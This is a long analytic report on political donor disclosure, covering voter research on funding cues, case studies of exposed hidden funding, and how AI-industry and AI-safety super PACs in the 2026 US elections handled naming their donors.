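All these cases concern what a government may force a group to reveal, not what the group should tell the public voluntarily. A board that cites *NAACP v. Alabama* to a reporter has explained only why the state can't force the group to hand over its list. A donor may also be at risk even when the legal claim for privacy is weak. Courts require strong evidence before they override a disclosure law, but a board can protect a frightened junior employee who donates on much weaker evidence.

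## What voters do with information about funding

Courts let governments require super PACs to name their donors mainly because judges expect voters to use the names. Political scientists have tested that expectation since the early 1990s. Few voters look for information about funding, but it changes some people's opinions, usually by a small amount and mostly when someone else shows it to them.

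### How a funding cue works

A funding cue is information about who paid for a message, which people use to judge the message. Suppose a voter hasn't read a long ballot measure about car insurance and thinks it is as likely to raise her premiums as to lower them. Then she learns that insurers are funding the campaign to pass it. If she believes insurers would fund eight in ten measures that raise premiums and one in ten that lower them, the chance that this one will raise hers goes from 50 percent to about 89 percent (0.8 divided by the sum of 0.8 and 0.1).

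This only works if the voter notices who is paying and recognizes the name. She can learn something from "Insurance companies," but not from "Citizens for Safety" unless she knows who is behind it. She also has to know what the funder wants and believe that it is spending money to get it. If she thinks insurers back whichever side looks likely to win, their support gives her no evidence about premiums, and her estimate should stay at 50 percent.

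Knowing how much a group spent can also help voters. Burnett, Garrett and McCubbins note in *The Dilemma of Direct Democracy* that a group's spending suggests how strongly it holds its view, which makes its endorsement a better guide. A group that spends $30 million supporting a measure presumably cares more about it than one that only endorses it.

Wood (2021), in *Learning from Campaign Finance Information*, argues that voters learn more from a candidate's funding than whether the candidate leans left or right. For instance, they may see a candidate who turns away anonymous money as more honest.

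### Evidence from ballot measures

Much of the case for funding cues goes back to *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias* (Lupia 1994). In November 1988 Californians voted on five competing measures about car insurance. Insurers spent more than $65 million on the campaigns, trial lawyers about $15 million and consumer activists about $2 million. Lupia surveyed 339 voters in Los Angeles County as they left the polls, testing their knowledge of the measures and of the insurance industry's positions.

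Voters who knew little about the measures but knew the industry's position voted almost exactly like well-informed voters, differing by no more than 2.5 percentage points on any measure. Voters who knew neither differed from the well informed by 8 to 49 points.

That result looks neat partly because of how Lupia scored the answers. He gave credit for some blank answers, so nearly half of people guessing at random would have counted as well informed. The pattern is still clear when blanks are ignored and wrong answers lose points, with the first gap at 3 to 8 points and the second at 11 to 36.

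But Lupia could not randomly assign who knew the industry's position, and the people who knew it may have followed the campaign more closely. He also asked voters where the insurers stood, not who was paying for the ads. Some of the industry's money went through groups with consumer-friendly names, and reporters who read the disclosure reports may have helped voters learn who funded those groups. After $65 million of campaigning, though, plenty of voters could have known what insurers wanted without any disclosure law.

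Burnett and colleagues ran a similar survey in 2008, asking 1,002 voters at San Diego polling places about Proposition 7. The measure would have required California's utilities to get half their power from renewable sources by 2025. Voters who knew that the utilities opposed the measure voted much like voters who could answer basic questions about it, as Lupia would have predicted.

However, the researchers had also asked people what energy policy they wanted, and neither kind of knowledge made people more likely to vote in line with it. Many supporters of renewable energy voted no on Proposition 7, perhaps because people tend to reject measures they find complicated. The utilities' opposition was also a poor guide to whether the measure would be good for clean power, because several environmental groups opposed it too.

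### Whether disclosure adds anything

The political scientist David Primo challenges the courts' reasoning by accepting that cues can help voters but asking whether disclosure laws give them cues they wouldn't otherwise have. His paper *Information at the Margin* reports an experiment in which 1,066 registered voters in Florida considered a ballot measure to end a tax break for businesses that knowingly employ unauthorized immigrants. One group got only the measure's text. A second could also open ten news articles, a voter guide and two ads. A third could open all of that plus two articles that drew on campaign finance reports. Everyone then had to say which side each of 13 interest groups was on.

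The first two groups got an average of 4.8 right and the third got 5.7, but most of that difference was probably luck. Only about one in ten people in the third group opened either of the finance articles, and those who read one along with the voter guide did no better than those who read the guide alone. People in the third group who opened nothing also beat people in the second group who opened nothing by about the same margin, 0.9, which disclosure can't explain.

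The Institute for Justice, which litigates against disclosure laws, paid for the survey, and Primo presented the results as an expert witness in such cases. The design is still good, and it gave the finance articles more prominence than they get in a typical campaign. But a voter can probably guess which side the American Immigration Lawyers Association is on without a finance report. Primo didn't test a group with a bland name and surprising donors, which is the kind of group the AI dispute is about.

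People also say they use this information more than they do. *Mandatory Disclosure for Ballot-Initiative Campaigns*, a summary by the Institute for Free Speech, which is critical of disclosure mandates, reports figures from a survey by Dick Carpenter. More than 70 percent of respondents said that knowing a measure's donors would influence their view of it, but only 38 percent said they usually looked them up. The true share is probably lower, since people like to claim they look things up before voting.

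### What happens when an ad names its donors

A group with an unfamiliar name has an advantage. In *Attacks without Consequence*, Dowling and Wichowsky (2015) ran three experiments in which people watched the same attack ad with different sponsors. Voters tend to punish candidates who attack an opponent, but candidates could avoid much of that punishment if a party ran the ad, and even more if an outside group did. The most likely reason, according to the paper, is that many voters don't connect the group's ad with the candidate it helps.

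Lesenyie's *Reading the Fine Print* found that people generally rated unknown groups as credible and took their advice, while many rejected the same kind of argument from a sponsor they distrusted. So an unpopular donor gains by using a pleasant name. The paper notes that a voter might confuse the American Civil Rights Institute, which campaigned against affirmative action, with the American Civil Liberties Union. It also cites California's Proposition 16 of 2010, which would have made it harder for local governments to start selling electricity. Its backers called it the Taxpayers Right to Vote Act, and one utility, PG&E, gave $46.4 million of the $46.5 million behind it, but the measure lost.

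Naming the donors takes away part of the advantage that ads from unknown groups have over ads from candidates. In an experiment with an attack ad from an unknown group, Dowling and Wichowsky (2013) found that people supported the attacked candidate more after seeing who had funded the ad. *Sponsorship, Disclosure, and Donors* (Ridout, Franz and Fowler, 2015) found that ads from unknown groups worked better than ads from candidates, and that disclosing the donors made the two equally effective. Groups with small donors did no better under disclosure than groups with large ones.

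That last finding doesn't fit well with the theory of the funding cue. If voters were reasoning from the donors' interests, they should have favored a group funded by thousands of ordinary people over one funded by a few rich ones. Disclosure seems to have worked more as a general reminder that somebody had paid for the ad. An AI safety advocacy group shouldn't assume that viewers would like its ads more if they knew researchers had funded them.

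*Examining the Effect of Disclaimer Options on the Effectiveness of Group Advertising* (Dowling, Fowler and colleagues, 2016), a later paper by the same researchers, tested different wordings of the disclaimer. The 2,020 participants, recruited online, saw an ad attacking a fictional state senator. In most versions, the sponsor was a fictional group called USA Forward. One version named the group's top donors, including "Ted Clayton ($3 million)" and the MFG Corporation. Another said that USA Forward "does not disclose the identity of its donors."

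Every version of the ad lowered Erickson's rating by more than one point on a five-point scale, and only 16 percent of participants said they would vote for him. He did somewhat better when the ad listed its top donors, about as well as when his opponent sponsored it, but this result was not clearly different from the result for an ad with no disclaimer. The line admitting that the group hid its donors had almost no effect. Participants could not have known what a donor like Ted Clayton wanted from the state senate, so the list can only have worked by showing that a few people had given a lot of money.

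In 2013, the same two researchers had found that secrecy did more damage than disclosure. According to Raw Story's *Disclosing donors hurts political attack ads but keeping them secret hurts worse* (2013), the ad lost more of its effect when participants learned that the group was keeping its donors secret than when they learned the top donors' names. The format probably matters. Participants in the earlier experiment, described in *Does It Matter Who's Behind the Curtain*, learned about the secrecy from a news article, while those in 2016 got half a sentence at the end of an ad.

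A super PAC has to say in a federal ad that it paid for the ad, but it doesn't have to list its donors there. Someone who sees an ad from Think Big or Jobs and Democracy, which belong to different networks, gets the committee's name and no hint about AI.

### What voters think of candidates with hidden backers

Candidates can lose support over anonymous money that they neither raised nor controlled. In one survey experiment, 504 people compared two invented candidates in a state senate primary. Some also read grades that a transparency group had given the candidates. One got a "C" because the groups supporting her let their donors stay anonymous, and the other got an "A" because she and her supporters disclosed more than the law required. The candidate with the "C" lost about 9 points on a 100-point scale of how likely people were to vote for her, and the candidate with the "A" gained about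 4.

A follow-up experiment gave 1,490 people much more information about the candidates, including their positions on immigration and sex education. Participants were still about 6 percentage points more likely to choose a candidate who discouraged anonymous money than one who had its support. Missing a filing deadline made a candidate about 12 points less likely to be chosen, so voters in the experiment objected more to a missed deadline than to legal anonymous funding.

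These were primaries, where voters can't choose by party. In 2019 the political scientist Samuel Rhodes and three colleagues found that support from dark money groups put voters off even in a general election, but that the candidate's party mattered more. In another experiment, 390 people chose between fictional candidates for governor. The half who saw only the candidates' funding avoided those who depended on one big donor or on money from other states. Among the other half, who also saw each candidate's party, ideology and experience, only the preference for in-state money remained. Labeling the largest donor's identity as "not disclosed" made no clear difference.

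The preference for in-state funding survives, which is bad news for both AI networks. Their largest named donors work in the San Francisco Bay Area and have paid for campaigns in Utah, Texas, New York and South Carolina.

Participants in these experiments rated candidates minutes after reading a few facts a researcher gave them. Abby Wood and Christian Grose's 2022 study of the FEC's early audits offers better evidence of what happens in a real election. After the 1976 election, the agency audited randomly chosen House campaigns. Incumbents whose audits revealed violations won a smaller share of the vote the next time. Because the selection was random, the FEC wasn't targeting members who were already in trouble, but chance didn't determine who had violations. Voters were reacting to violations, so we shouldn't expect the same penalty for a lawful pass-through.

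Philanthropy Roundtable's *What Social Science Tells Us About Forced Donor Disclosure*, a review from an association of donors that opposes disclosure laws, concludes that the benefits fall short of what reformers promise. It has a point that few voters use the information. But the experiments also suggest that campaigns gain by hiding their donors. The gain is modest, and it shrinks when a journalist or watchdog draws attention to the secrecy.

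### The people who read the filings

Journalists, opponents and officials read campaign finance reports far more than voters do, and most voters who learn anything from the reports learn it from those readers. This has not been a reliable way for voters to get the information. Primo cites Raymond La Raja's count of campaign finance stories in 194 newspapers from 2002 to 2004. Each newspaper ran an average of about three a year, and fewer than one in five of the stories analyzed the money in any depth.

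Coverage of AI money has been much heavier. Bellingcat, the Intercept and Campaign Legal Center all built investigations on FEC filings. Lawmakers also pay attention to this money. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge 2026), an analysis in the Intercept, describes the AI super PACs as following the model the cryptocurrency industry used in 2024, which was to build an enormous fund, punish candidates who wanted regulation and reward allies in both parties. The threat works only if members of Congress know who is behind it, but voters don't need to know, and the ads can be about anything.

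Rivals can also turn a filing into a memorable attack. In South Carolina, two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million backing Senator Darline Graham, and her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline". Andrews won, as Stan reported. Most of the Republicans whom either AI network supported in close races also lost that night, so the nickname may have had little effect on the result.

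In *Disclosure in Democracy*, Denes, Scanlon and Schulz (2022) used hand-collected data on a decade of dark money and found that groups spent it just before elections, and were more likely to use it in competitive races and in places where people had less information. Voters in these conditions would benefit most from knowing who funds a group, but they are the least likely to find out.

### The AI networks' ads in 2026

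The ads from the 2026 campaign show how much voters could have learned from knowing who paid for them. Koltai reviewed more than 300 online video campaigns and found that the AI networks' ads often didn't mention AI at all. Leading the Future funds both Think Big and American Mission. In Utah, Think Big told voters they could trust Ben McAdams, a Democrat, because he "fought back against MAGA". In Texas, American Mission promoted the Republican Chris Gober as a "MAGA warrior".

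Public First Action's network did the same. In Texas, Defending Our Values ran ads for the Republican Carlos De La Cruz and Jobs and Democracy ran ads for the Democrat Colin Allred, and none of the ads mentioned AI. Many voters distrust AI, but the safety side's consultants presumably concluded that voters in those races cared more about Trump.

Suppose a Utah viewer wonders who paid for the McAdams ad. The disclaimer names Think Big, and she can use FEC reports to trace its funding to Leading the Future and its named donors. She can conclude that people who want lighter AI regulation prefer McAdams to his opponent. If she also finds the Gober ad, she learns that the people who praised McAdams for fighting MAGA also praised a candidate in another state for belonging to it. That might make her trust the McAdams ad less, even if everything it says about him is true.

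A Texan who traces the Allred ad's funding can follow it from Jobs and Democracy to Public First Action, sometimes through a third committee, but no further. She can learn that Public First Action wants stricter AI rules, which is the most useful part of the cue because it tells her why the group might like Allred. She can't judge whose interests those rules would serve, though, and press coverage may point her to Anthropic, which says its gifts couldn't pay for such ads.

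The cue is also weaker when a super PAC backs someone who was going to win anyway, because donors who want a lawmaker's goodwill have reason to do that whatever the lawmaker thinks about AI. Sledge found in late October that only 5 percent of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. Voters can infer less about a candidate's views from Leading the Future's support for a safe incumbent than from its spending in a close primary.

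Public distrust of AI might make any AI donor a liability. Koltai cites polls in which distrust of AI crosses party lines. On election night, voters rejected AI data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, which campaigns against corporate influence, told Sledge that the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout".

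Voters can distrust AI without being willing to drop a candidate over AI money. If a pollster asked whether such money would put them off, most would probably say yes, just as most of Carpenter's respondents said that donors' names would influence them. But that question draws their attention to the donor, whereas a ballot doesn't mention donors and usually lists the candidate's party.

### The race for New York's 12th district

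Funding cues should have worked especially well in the June 2026 Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district. Voters couldn't use party labels to choose between candidates, the press corps was large, and the race drew more AI money than any other. One candidate, state assemblyman Alex Bores, had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's law on the safety of advanced AI models. Leading the Future tried to defeat him, while Public First's network tried to elect him.

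Sledge counts $21.3 million in spending for or against Bores, about two fifths of everything the two networks spent on primaries. Stan's figures, more than $8.1 million against him and about $15 million for him, add up to roughly $2 million more than Sledge's total. Either total is unusually large for one primary. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, another state assemblyman.

Lasher's win has several possible explanations, and one result can't separate them, though people on each side could read it as a verdict on AI money. Leading the Future's ads may have worked, or voters may have disliked seeing AI donors fight over their district and punished the candidate with the most AI money behind him. Lasher had also once worked for the retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler, and might have won without either effect. Because Lasher campaigned on AI safety too, a voter who worried about AI could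 choose him without giving up much. It would take a survey of the district's voters to find out how many even knew who had paid for the ads.

Voters could have learned more about who funded the attacks on Bores than about who funded his side. FEC reports tied the attacks to named people with a stake in AI companies. The sum on his side was larger, but most of it came through Public First Action, which doesn't name its donors.

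## What happens when hidden funding comes out

A leak, a lawsuit or a careless filing could identify Public First Action's unnamed donors, and its board has to consider what would follow. Of the other groups whose hidden donors were identified, one closed within four months and another was spending far more a decade later.

### The Sierra Club and Chesapeake Energy

The Sierra Club, a US environmental group, is the closest parallel to an AI safety group funded by an AI company. TIME's *How the Sierra Club Took Millions From the Natural Gas Industry* revealed on February 2, 2012 that the Club had accepted more than $25 million from the gas industry between 2007 and 2010. Most of it came from Aubrey McClendon, chief executive of the fracking company Chesapeake Energy. The money paid for Beyond Coal, the Club's campaign against coal power. Chesapeake stood to gain, because utilities that close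 coal plants often burn gas instead.

The Club already opposed coal, so the gifts didn't require it to change its mind about that, but there was trouble over gas. In October 2009 its New York chapter called for a ban on fracking. Burger (2012), a chapter leader, recalls in *Fracking* that the national office said the resolution contradicted Club policy and told members not to speak about it publicly. That November, chapter delegates flew to San Francisco to lobby the national board. Its better-informed members told them the country needed gas as a "bridge fuel". The same year, Carl Pope, then the Club's executive director, was traveling with McClendon to promote gas over coal. Some of the New York members suspected that gas money was involved, but the Club did not tell them until 2012.

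Michael Brune replaced Pope in March 2010, found out about the gifts and persuaded the board to end them that summer, though Chesapeake says the decision was mutual. The Club gave up another $30 million that Brune said Chesapeake had promised verbally, and had to cut staff. Brune's memo to the board said that the size and secrecy of the gifts had kept the Club from being open with its supporters. The Club kept the gifts secret for another year and a half.

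An insider tipped off a trade newsletter. According to Corporate Crime Reporter's *Sierra Club Tells Members We Don’t Take Money from Chesapeake Energy* (2012), two activists in West Virginia emailed Brune to ask whether the Club had taken Chesapeake's money. He replied that it did not and would not. That was true at the time, but it left out the money the Club had taken over the previous five years. The Club's spokesperson gave the newsletter the same answer, then did not respond for two days when the reporter asked about past donations. By the time Brune was ready to talk to the newsletter, he had given the story to TIME.

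There is little sign that the exposure hurt the Sierra Club's finances. Tax returns compiled in Siviq's *Sierra Club* show that spending rose from $91.2 million in 2011 to $101.5 million in 2012, the year of the exposure, while net assets grew by $4.7 million. Income that year therefore can't have fallen much, if at all. ProPublica's *Sierra Club* lists revenue of $98.2 million in 2013, $104.4 million in 2014 and $169 million in 2024. Michael Bloomberg's 2011 pledge of $50 million to Beyond Coal could have hidden a loss of smaller donors. Brune kept his job until the end of 2021.

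The Club lost trust among its volunteers. Burger wrote that the national office had a long way to go to restore it, and wondered whether environmental groups' complicity had encouraged President Obama to support more gas drilling. By June 2012 the Club was running a campaign called Beyond Natural Gas, according to a critic in the National Center for Public Policy Research's *CEO of Chesapeake Energy to Be Questioned About $26 Million Gift* (2012). But Sierra Club's *Clean Energy*, the new director Brune's own statement, dates the biggest changes to 2010, before the press reported the funding. That year the board rewrote its gift policy and refused money from all fossil fuel companies and their executives.

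Nobody has shown that the gifts bought the Club's position on gas. Brune says they came with no conditions. Other environmentalists, including Robert F. Kennedy Jr., praised gas in those years, and in September 2010, after the board had refused further gas money, its chairman still called gas a "flawed but necessary transition fuel". Burger, however, remembers the Club's tone changing more quickly once Brune arrived. The members who had argued for a fracking ban in 2009 would have wanted to know about the money whether or not it had influenced anyone.

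### Coca-Cola's obesity scientists

The Global Energy Balance Network shut down after its funding from Coca-Cola became public. The company gave $1.5 million to start the group in 2014. The university scientists who led it argued that people worried too much about what they ate and too little about exercise. The group presented itself as a source of independent science, and its website did not mention Coca-Cola until Yoni Freedhoff, an obesity doctor in Ottawa, asked who was paying for it. The site was registered to Coca-Cola's headquarters in Atlanta.

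The *New York Times* reported in August 2015 that Coca-Cola was funding the network. The network said Coca-Cola had no input into its work. In November the Associated Press obtained emails showing that the company had helped choose the group's leaders and edit its mission statement. That month the University of Colorado returned $1 million to Coca-Cola, the company's chief science officer announced her retirement, and the network shut down. The University of South Carolina kept its $500,000. Coca-Cola also published a list of its payments for health research and partnerships, totaling almost $120 million over five years.

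The network had one important donor and nothing to offer except its scientists' credibility, so it had little else to rely on, whereas the Sierra Club had hundreds of thousands of members who also cared about hiking trails and coal plants. The false denial probably mattered too, since the network survived for more than three months after the first story but only about a week after the emails came out.

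### California's $11 million

Hidden funding had legal consequences in California in 2012. Three weeks before the November election, an Arizona nonprofit called Americans for Responsible Leadership gave $11 million to a committee fighting Proposition 30, a tax increase, and supporting Proposition 32, which would have restricted unions' political fundraising. The nonprofit had never been active in California politics. After the watchdog group Common Cause complained, the state's campaign finance regulator, the Fair Political Practices Commission (FPPC), sued for the nonprofit's records.

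The day before the vote, Americans for Responsible Leadership admitted that it was only an intermediary. It said the money came from Americans for Job Security through the Center to Protect Patient Rights. The FPPC's *Americans for Responsible Leadership Admits Campaign Money Laundering, Discloses $11 Million Donor* presented this as a success in revealing the "true source".

A year later the commission decided that the admission was legally wrong. Americans for Job Security had raised the money for issue ads, which did not require donor disclosure in California, and had passed it to the Center without earmarking it, so the Center was the source under state law. The Center had also sent $4.08 million to a second committee through another nonprofit. On the eve of the election, Californians had therefore learned the name of a group that was closer to the original donors but was not the legal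 source, and they had not learned the name of any individual donor. Records that came out later identified some of the donors, including the investor Charles Schwab and the philanthropist Eli Broad, who had publicly supported the tax increase.

The two nonprofits agreed to pay $1 million, a record for the state, in a settlement that the commission approved on October 17, 2013 (Winuk, 2014, *In the Matter of Americans for Responsible Leadership*). Jones (2013) reported in *State gets $1M campaign finance settlement* that each paid half and that there was no evidence of a willful violation. The penalty came to less than 7 cents for each dollar they had moved. The commission also demanded the full $15.08 million from the two committees that had received it.

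Voters approved the tax increase and rejected the limits on unions, so the donors lost both campaigns. The governor's campaign for the tax could explain much of that. In 2014 California passed a law that required nonprofits that spent more than certain amounts on campaigns in the state to identify donors. For large funders who rely on nonprofits to give quietly, the law was probably a bigger setback than the fine.

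### Chorus and the online creators

In August 2025 *Wired* reported that the Sixteen Thirty Fund, a large Democratic-aligned 501(c)(4), was funding a training program for online political commentators. Chorus, the nonprofit arm of a marketing company, ran the program. Creators could receive up to $8,000 a month, and the people Chorus approached that June had at least 13 million followers combined, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *Dark Money Group Allegedly Bankrolling Democrat Social Media Influencers in Secret*. *Wired* had seen contracts that restricted what creators could say about the arrangement, and it quoted a Chorus lawyer telling creators that using a nonprofit avoided the disclaimers on political ads.

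The Sixteen Thirty Fund's spokesperson confirmed the link to The Daily Signal, a conservative outlet. Several creators said nobody had told them what to say. Taylor Lorenz, who wrote the *Wired* article, discussed the dispute in *How Top "Progressive" Influencers Compromised Their Independence*, published in Current Affairs, so some of the sharpest criticism came from the left. No regulator fined anyone, and the fund remained one of the largest on the left.

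Viewers who already knew that a commentator was a Democrat learned little about the commentator's slant from hearing that Democrats were paying, but they hadn't known that anyone was paying. Many of these creators present themselves as independent of the party and of corporate media, and the story damaged that claim more than it damaged the credibility of anything they had said about Trump.

### Two cases from AI

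Most of what the public knows about the child-safety case comes from the *San Francisco Standard*, whose findings other outlets repeated, but official documents support part of its reporting. OpenAI's interest in the campaign was public. In January 2026, OpenAI and Common Sense Media (2026), a nonprofit that advises parents on technology, announced a joint California ballot measure on children and AI, after each had proposed its own. A state filing, OpenAI's *Statement of Members* (2026), lists the campaign committee as the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition, "sponsored by OpenAI". The company's contact on the form is Ann O'Leary, the lawyer who had asked who was behind OpenAI's nonprofit critics.

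Not all the groups that the coalition recruited knew that OpenAI was funding it. According to a summary of the *Standard*'s reporting by Mysterium VPN, a company that blogs about privacy, emails to child-safety groups in February described the effort as sponsored by Common Sense. OpenAI appeared only in the fine print of an attached flyer, and the fine print was gone by March. Gizmodo reports that the coalition's website also left out OpenAI. The company was the main or only funder and had reportedly pledged $10 million, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Pledged $10 Million in Secret Funding*.

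Two of the fourteen organizations listed at the launch resigned when they found out about the funding, and a third learned of the connection from the reporter's phone call. Futurism called the coalition a front group. OpenAI had an obvious stake in the rules. That month, the privacy group EPIC (2026) pointed out that at least seven families had sued the company over teenagers' suicides and psychiatric hospitalizations. EPIC and other organizations were asking OpenAI to withdraw the measure because it would limit families' ability to sue, so the hidden funding alone can't explain the later course of the campaign. In August, OpenAI endorsed a child-safety bill from the legislature (OpenAI, *Senate Bill 1119*, 2026).

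The committee seems to have met its legal duty by naming its sponsor in state records. But partners who had lent their names and never thought to look there felt deceived.

Epoch AI, a research nonprofit, published FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI models, in November 2024. It did not say that OpenAI had paid for the work until December 20, the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's high score on the test. OpenAI also had access to many of the problems and solutions. In January 2025 a contractor who had worked on the project complained online that Epoch had not told the mathematicians who wrote the problems about the funding. Several of the mathematicians said they might not have taken part had they known.

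Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, conceded that the group should have bargained harder for the right to tell the benchmark's contributors about OpenAI's involvement. Its contract barred it from doing so until about the launch of o3. Epoch said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train models on the problems, and that it was holding some of them back as a check. Researchers kept using the benchmark, and Epoch now describes OpenAI's funding and access on the benchmark's page.

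### Groups that hid their donors and kept their standing

We know about these cases because someone found the money and thought it was worth a story. Reporters write less about groups whose donors turn out to be dull, and they can't write about funding that stays secret. The Brennan Center for Justice, which favors disclosure, counted about $1.9 billion of dark money in the 2024 federal elections, and very little of it led to a scandal about a particular donor. An estimate of the risk of scandal based on the Coca-Cola network would therefore be far too high.

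DonorsTrust, which sponsors donor-advised funds for conservative and libertarian donors, has always been open about keeping donors' names private and advertises this as a service. In 2013 *Mother Jones* called it the "dark-money ATM" of the conservative movement, and environmental groups traced its grants to organizations that disputed climate science. In 2021 it took in more than $1 billion, including two anonymous gifts of $425 million each.

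*Politico* reported in 2019 that a single anonymous donor had given the Sixteen Thirty Fund more than $50 million the year before. The fund still raised about $390 million in 2020, much more than in 2018. The *New York Times* then identified one of its main funders as Hansjörg Wyss, a Swiss billionaire. In 2024, Ohio's legislature banned foreign money from ballot campaigns, partly because of his giving. The fund kept operating, but the Gates Foundation said in 2025 that it would stop working with Arabella Advisors, the firm that managed the fund, after years of Republican attacks on the firm.

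Exposing even a very large donation can have little effect. In August 2022 reporters revealed that Barre Seid, an electronics manufacturer, had given a company worth $1.6 billion to Marble Freedom Trust, a conservative group led by the legal activist Leonard Leo. Leo's critics were outraged, but the people whose support he needed mostly agreed with Seid.

Groups that survive exposure can still suffer harm that nobody sees. A foundation may quietly not renew a grant, or a potential ally may not return a call. Revenue is also a poor measure of harm for groups with a few rich backers, because one large gift can hide the loss of thousands of small ones. The survival of these groups shows that exposure seldom destroys a large partisan fund, but not that it does no harm.

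### Experiments on exposed front groups

An experiment can avoid the selection problem by exposing every group in one condition and none in another. In 2007 the communication researcher Michael Pfau and three colleagues published a three-phase experiment with 388 participants on corporate front groups, whose pleasant names hide the companies behind them. Some participants were warned about such campaigns before they saw the messages, and some learned afterward who was responsible.

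While the front groups' sponsors stayed hidden, participants moved toward the sponsor's side of the issue. When the researchers exposed the deception, that shift disappeared and participants thought worse of the company. Warning people beforehand also made the messages less persuasive.

The result fits what happened to Coca-Cola but is weaker evidence about a group like Public First Action. Participants in the study learned that a company had deliberately misled them, while real voters may never hear about a donor or may hear only from a partisan source. The group in the study also had a name that misrepresented its purpose. Public First Action's name is vague, but it says openly that it wants stricter AI rules. If its unnamed donors want the same thing, naming them would not show that it had misled anyone about its aims.

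*Poisoning the Well* (2023), a newer experiment by the sociologists Edward Walker and Andrew Le, found that people who learned that an outside sponsor was secretly behind a local advocacy group trusted advocacy groups in general less. That should worry the rest of the AI safety field, because a scandal at one group could reduce trust in others that publish their funders, and those groups have no say in Public First Action's disclosure policy.

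### What made exposure costly

| Case | Did the donor have a stake that the audience would distrust? | What had the group led people to believe? | How did it come out? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Club | Yes, gas sales | That it fought polluters without taking their money | A tip, then the press | Lost trust; no clear loss of income |
| Coca-Cola's network | Yes, soft drinks | That its science was independent | A doctor's question, then emails | Closed within four months |
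| California, 2012 | Donors unknown to voters | That an Arizona group was the source | A complaint and a lawsuit | $1 million penalty; new law |
| Chorus | Little beyond shared politics | That the creators spoke only for themselves | Contracts seen by a reporter | Criticism; no fine |
| OpenAI's coalition | Yes, its own regulation | That it was a child-safety group's project | A reporter | Two of fourteen members left |
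| Epoch AI | Yes, a good score | Contributors assumed a neutral funder | A late note, then a contributor | An apology and fuller disclosure |
| DonorsTrust | Little beyond shared politics | That donors would stay private | Press investigations | Kept growing |

Discovery by outsiders did little damage by itself. Reporters investigated DonorsTrust and Chorus, and neither suffered much measurable harm. The worst outcomes came when a donor had a commercial interest in what the group said and the group had claimed, or let others assume, that it was independent of such interests. Coca-Cola's network and the Sierra Club both had these problems, but the network had a single main funder, while the Sierra Club had other money and other work.

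The people who punished a group were usually those who had vouched for it. Sierra Club chapters, child-safety organizations and mathematicians had given their time or their names, and some of them felt used. The general public mostly took little notice. California is the exception because a regulator there could impose fines.

Seven cases are too few to separate these causes properly, and they were chosen because they are well documented. Still, a group has less to fear from exposure than the famous scandals suggest if its hidden donors share its stated goals and its partners know that it keeps donors' names private.

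### How Public First Action compares

Public First Action's known donor, Anthropic, has a stake like Chesapeake's. It could gain from AI rules that fall harder on its competitors, as a gas company could gain from closing coal plants, although Anthropic would also have to obey the rules, while limits on coal did not apply to Chesapeake. Unlike Chesapeake, Anthropic announced its gifts, so there is nothing left to expose about them. Critics have known about the gifts since February 2026 and already cite them. Campaign Legal Center includes AI developers, Anthropic among them, in the more than $180 million that it says the industry's companies and leaders have put into political groups.

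Outsiders cannot tell whether the unnamed donors have such a conflict. An engineer who gave from her savings because she fears advanced AI would embarrass no one. An investor with a large stake in one AI company would be harder to explain, and so would money that turned out to come from Anthropic after all, given the condition on its gifts. No public evidence suggests that the donors include Anthropic or an investor of that kind.

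The group claims to be more honest than its opponents, though it doesn't claim to be neutral. It regularly complains that Leading the Future hides its real aims, and it told Transformer that "anti-regulatory voices are trying to buy" the election. It also asks AI companies to be transparent. Critics could therefore call it hypocritical for hiding its donors, even if every donor turned out to be harmless.

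AI safety advocacy groups have already disclosed less about their donors than their opponents do, and early evidence suggests this has done them little harm. In April, Transformer criticized one group and revealed that it was keeping its donors secret, but did not name them. Two months later the group said it had raised $20 million in ten days, and by the eve of the election its transfers to super PACs had more than quadrupled. The criticism may have kept some donors or allies away, but if so, others more than replaced their money.

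A leak could also reveal the names of Public First Action's donors. In most of the cases above, someone inside or close to the project supplied the evidence, and the group's donors, fundraisers, lawyers and staff could do the same. Coverage of Greg Brockman's canceled donation showed that employees of AI companies will talk to reporters about political gifts.

Refusing to comment leaves fewer claims that a leak could prove false than answering as the Sierra Club and Coca-Cola's scientists did. Public First Action has made very few such claims about its unnamed donors. The main ones are its fundraising totals and Brad Carson's statement that the donors include staff of OpenAI and other technology companies. If the names came out and showed that a few rich investors had given nearly all the money, Carson's statement would look accurate but misleading, like Brune's email to West Virginia.

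## Arguments for disclosing less than, as much as or more than opponents

Public First Action has suffered little so far for keeping its donors private, but either its board or its critics could still be wrong about whether it should. The arguments depend partly on facts about this dispute and partly on what a group owes the voters it is trying to persuade.

### The handicap argument

Two billionaires and their venture capital firm supply most of Leading the Future's money. If a safety group publishes names that the law lets it withhold, some donors will give less or nothing, and the group may lose races it could have won. Someone who believes that badly regulated AI could kill millions of people would think this harm far outweighs the benefit of a list few voters will read. The argument is stronger for Public First Action because it cannot spend Anthropic's $40 million on candidate ads.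 According to Transformer, that restriction could keep the group from matching its opponents. Its election work depends on its other donors, who are the ones it would have to name.

But the gap has narrowed. Axios reported in July that safety groups were still far behind the industry in fundraising. By mid-October, safety groups and individual donors had spent nearly as much on federal races as Leading the Future's super PAC had paid out. In the New York primary, the safety side outspent the industry side but lost.

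It is also unclear whether disclosing donors' names drives away much money. Abby Wood's study of state elections found an extra loss of donors of about 2 percentage points, according to USC Gould, the law school where she teaches. Losing that share of the $24.3 million that Public First Action gave its three super PACs would have cost it about $500,000. Its donors are probably richer than the people in that study, though, and losing one $5 million donor would cost ten times as much.

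The best reply to the handicap argument is that it is a reason not to disclose more than an opponent, but a poor reason to disclose less. This reply doesn't depend on either estimate. Leading the Future raised its super PAC money from people who knew their names would become public. If Public First Action named the people behind its own super PAC money, it would accept a disadvantage its opponent already has, and it could still keep its other donors private, as Build American AI does.

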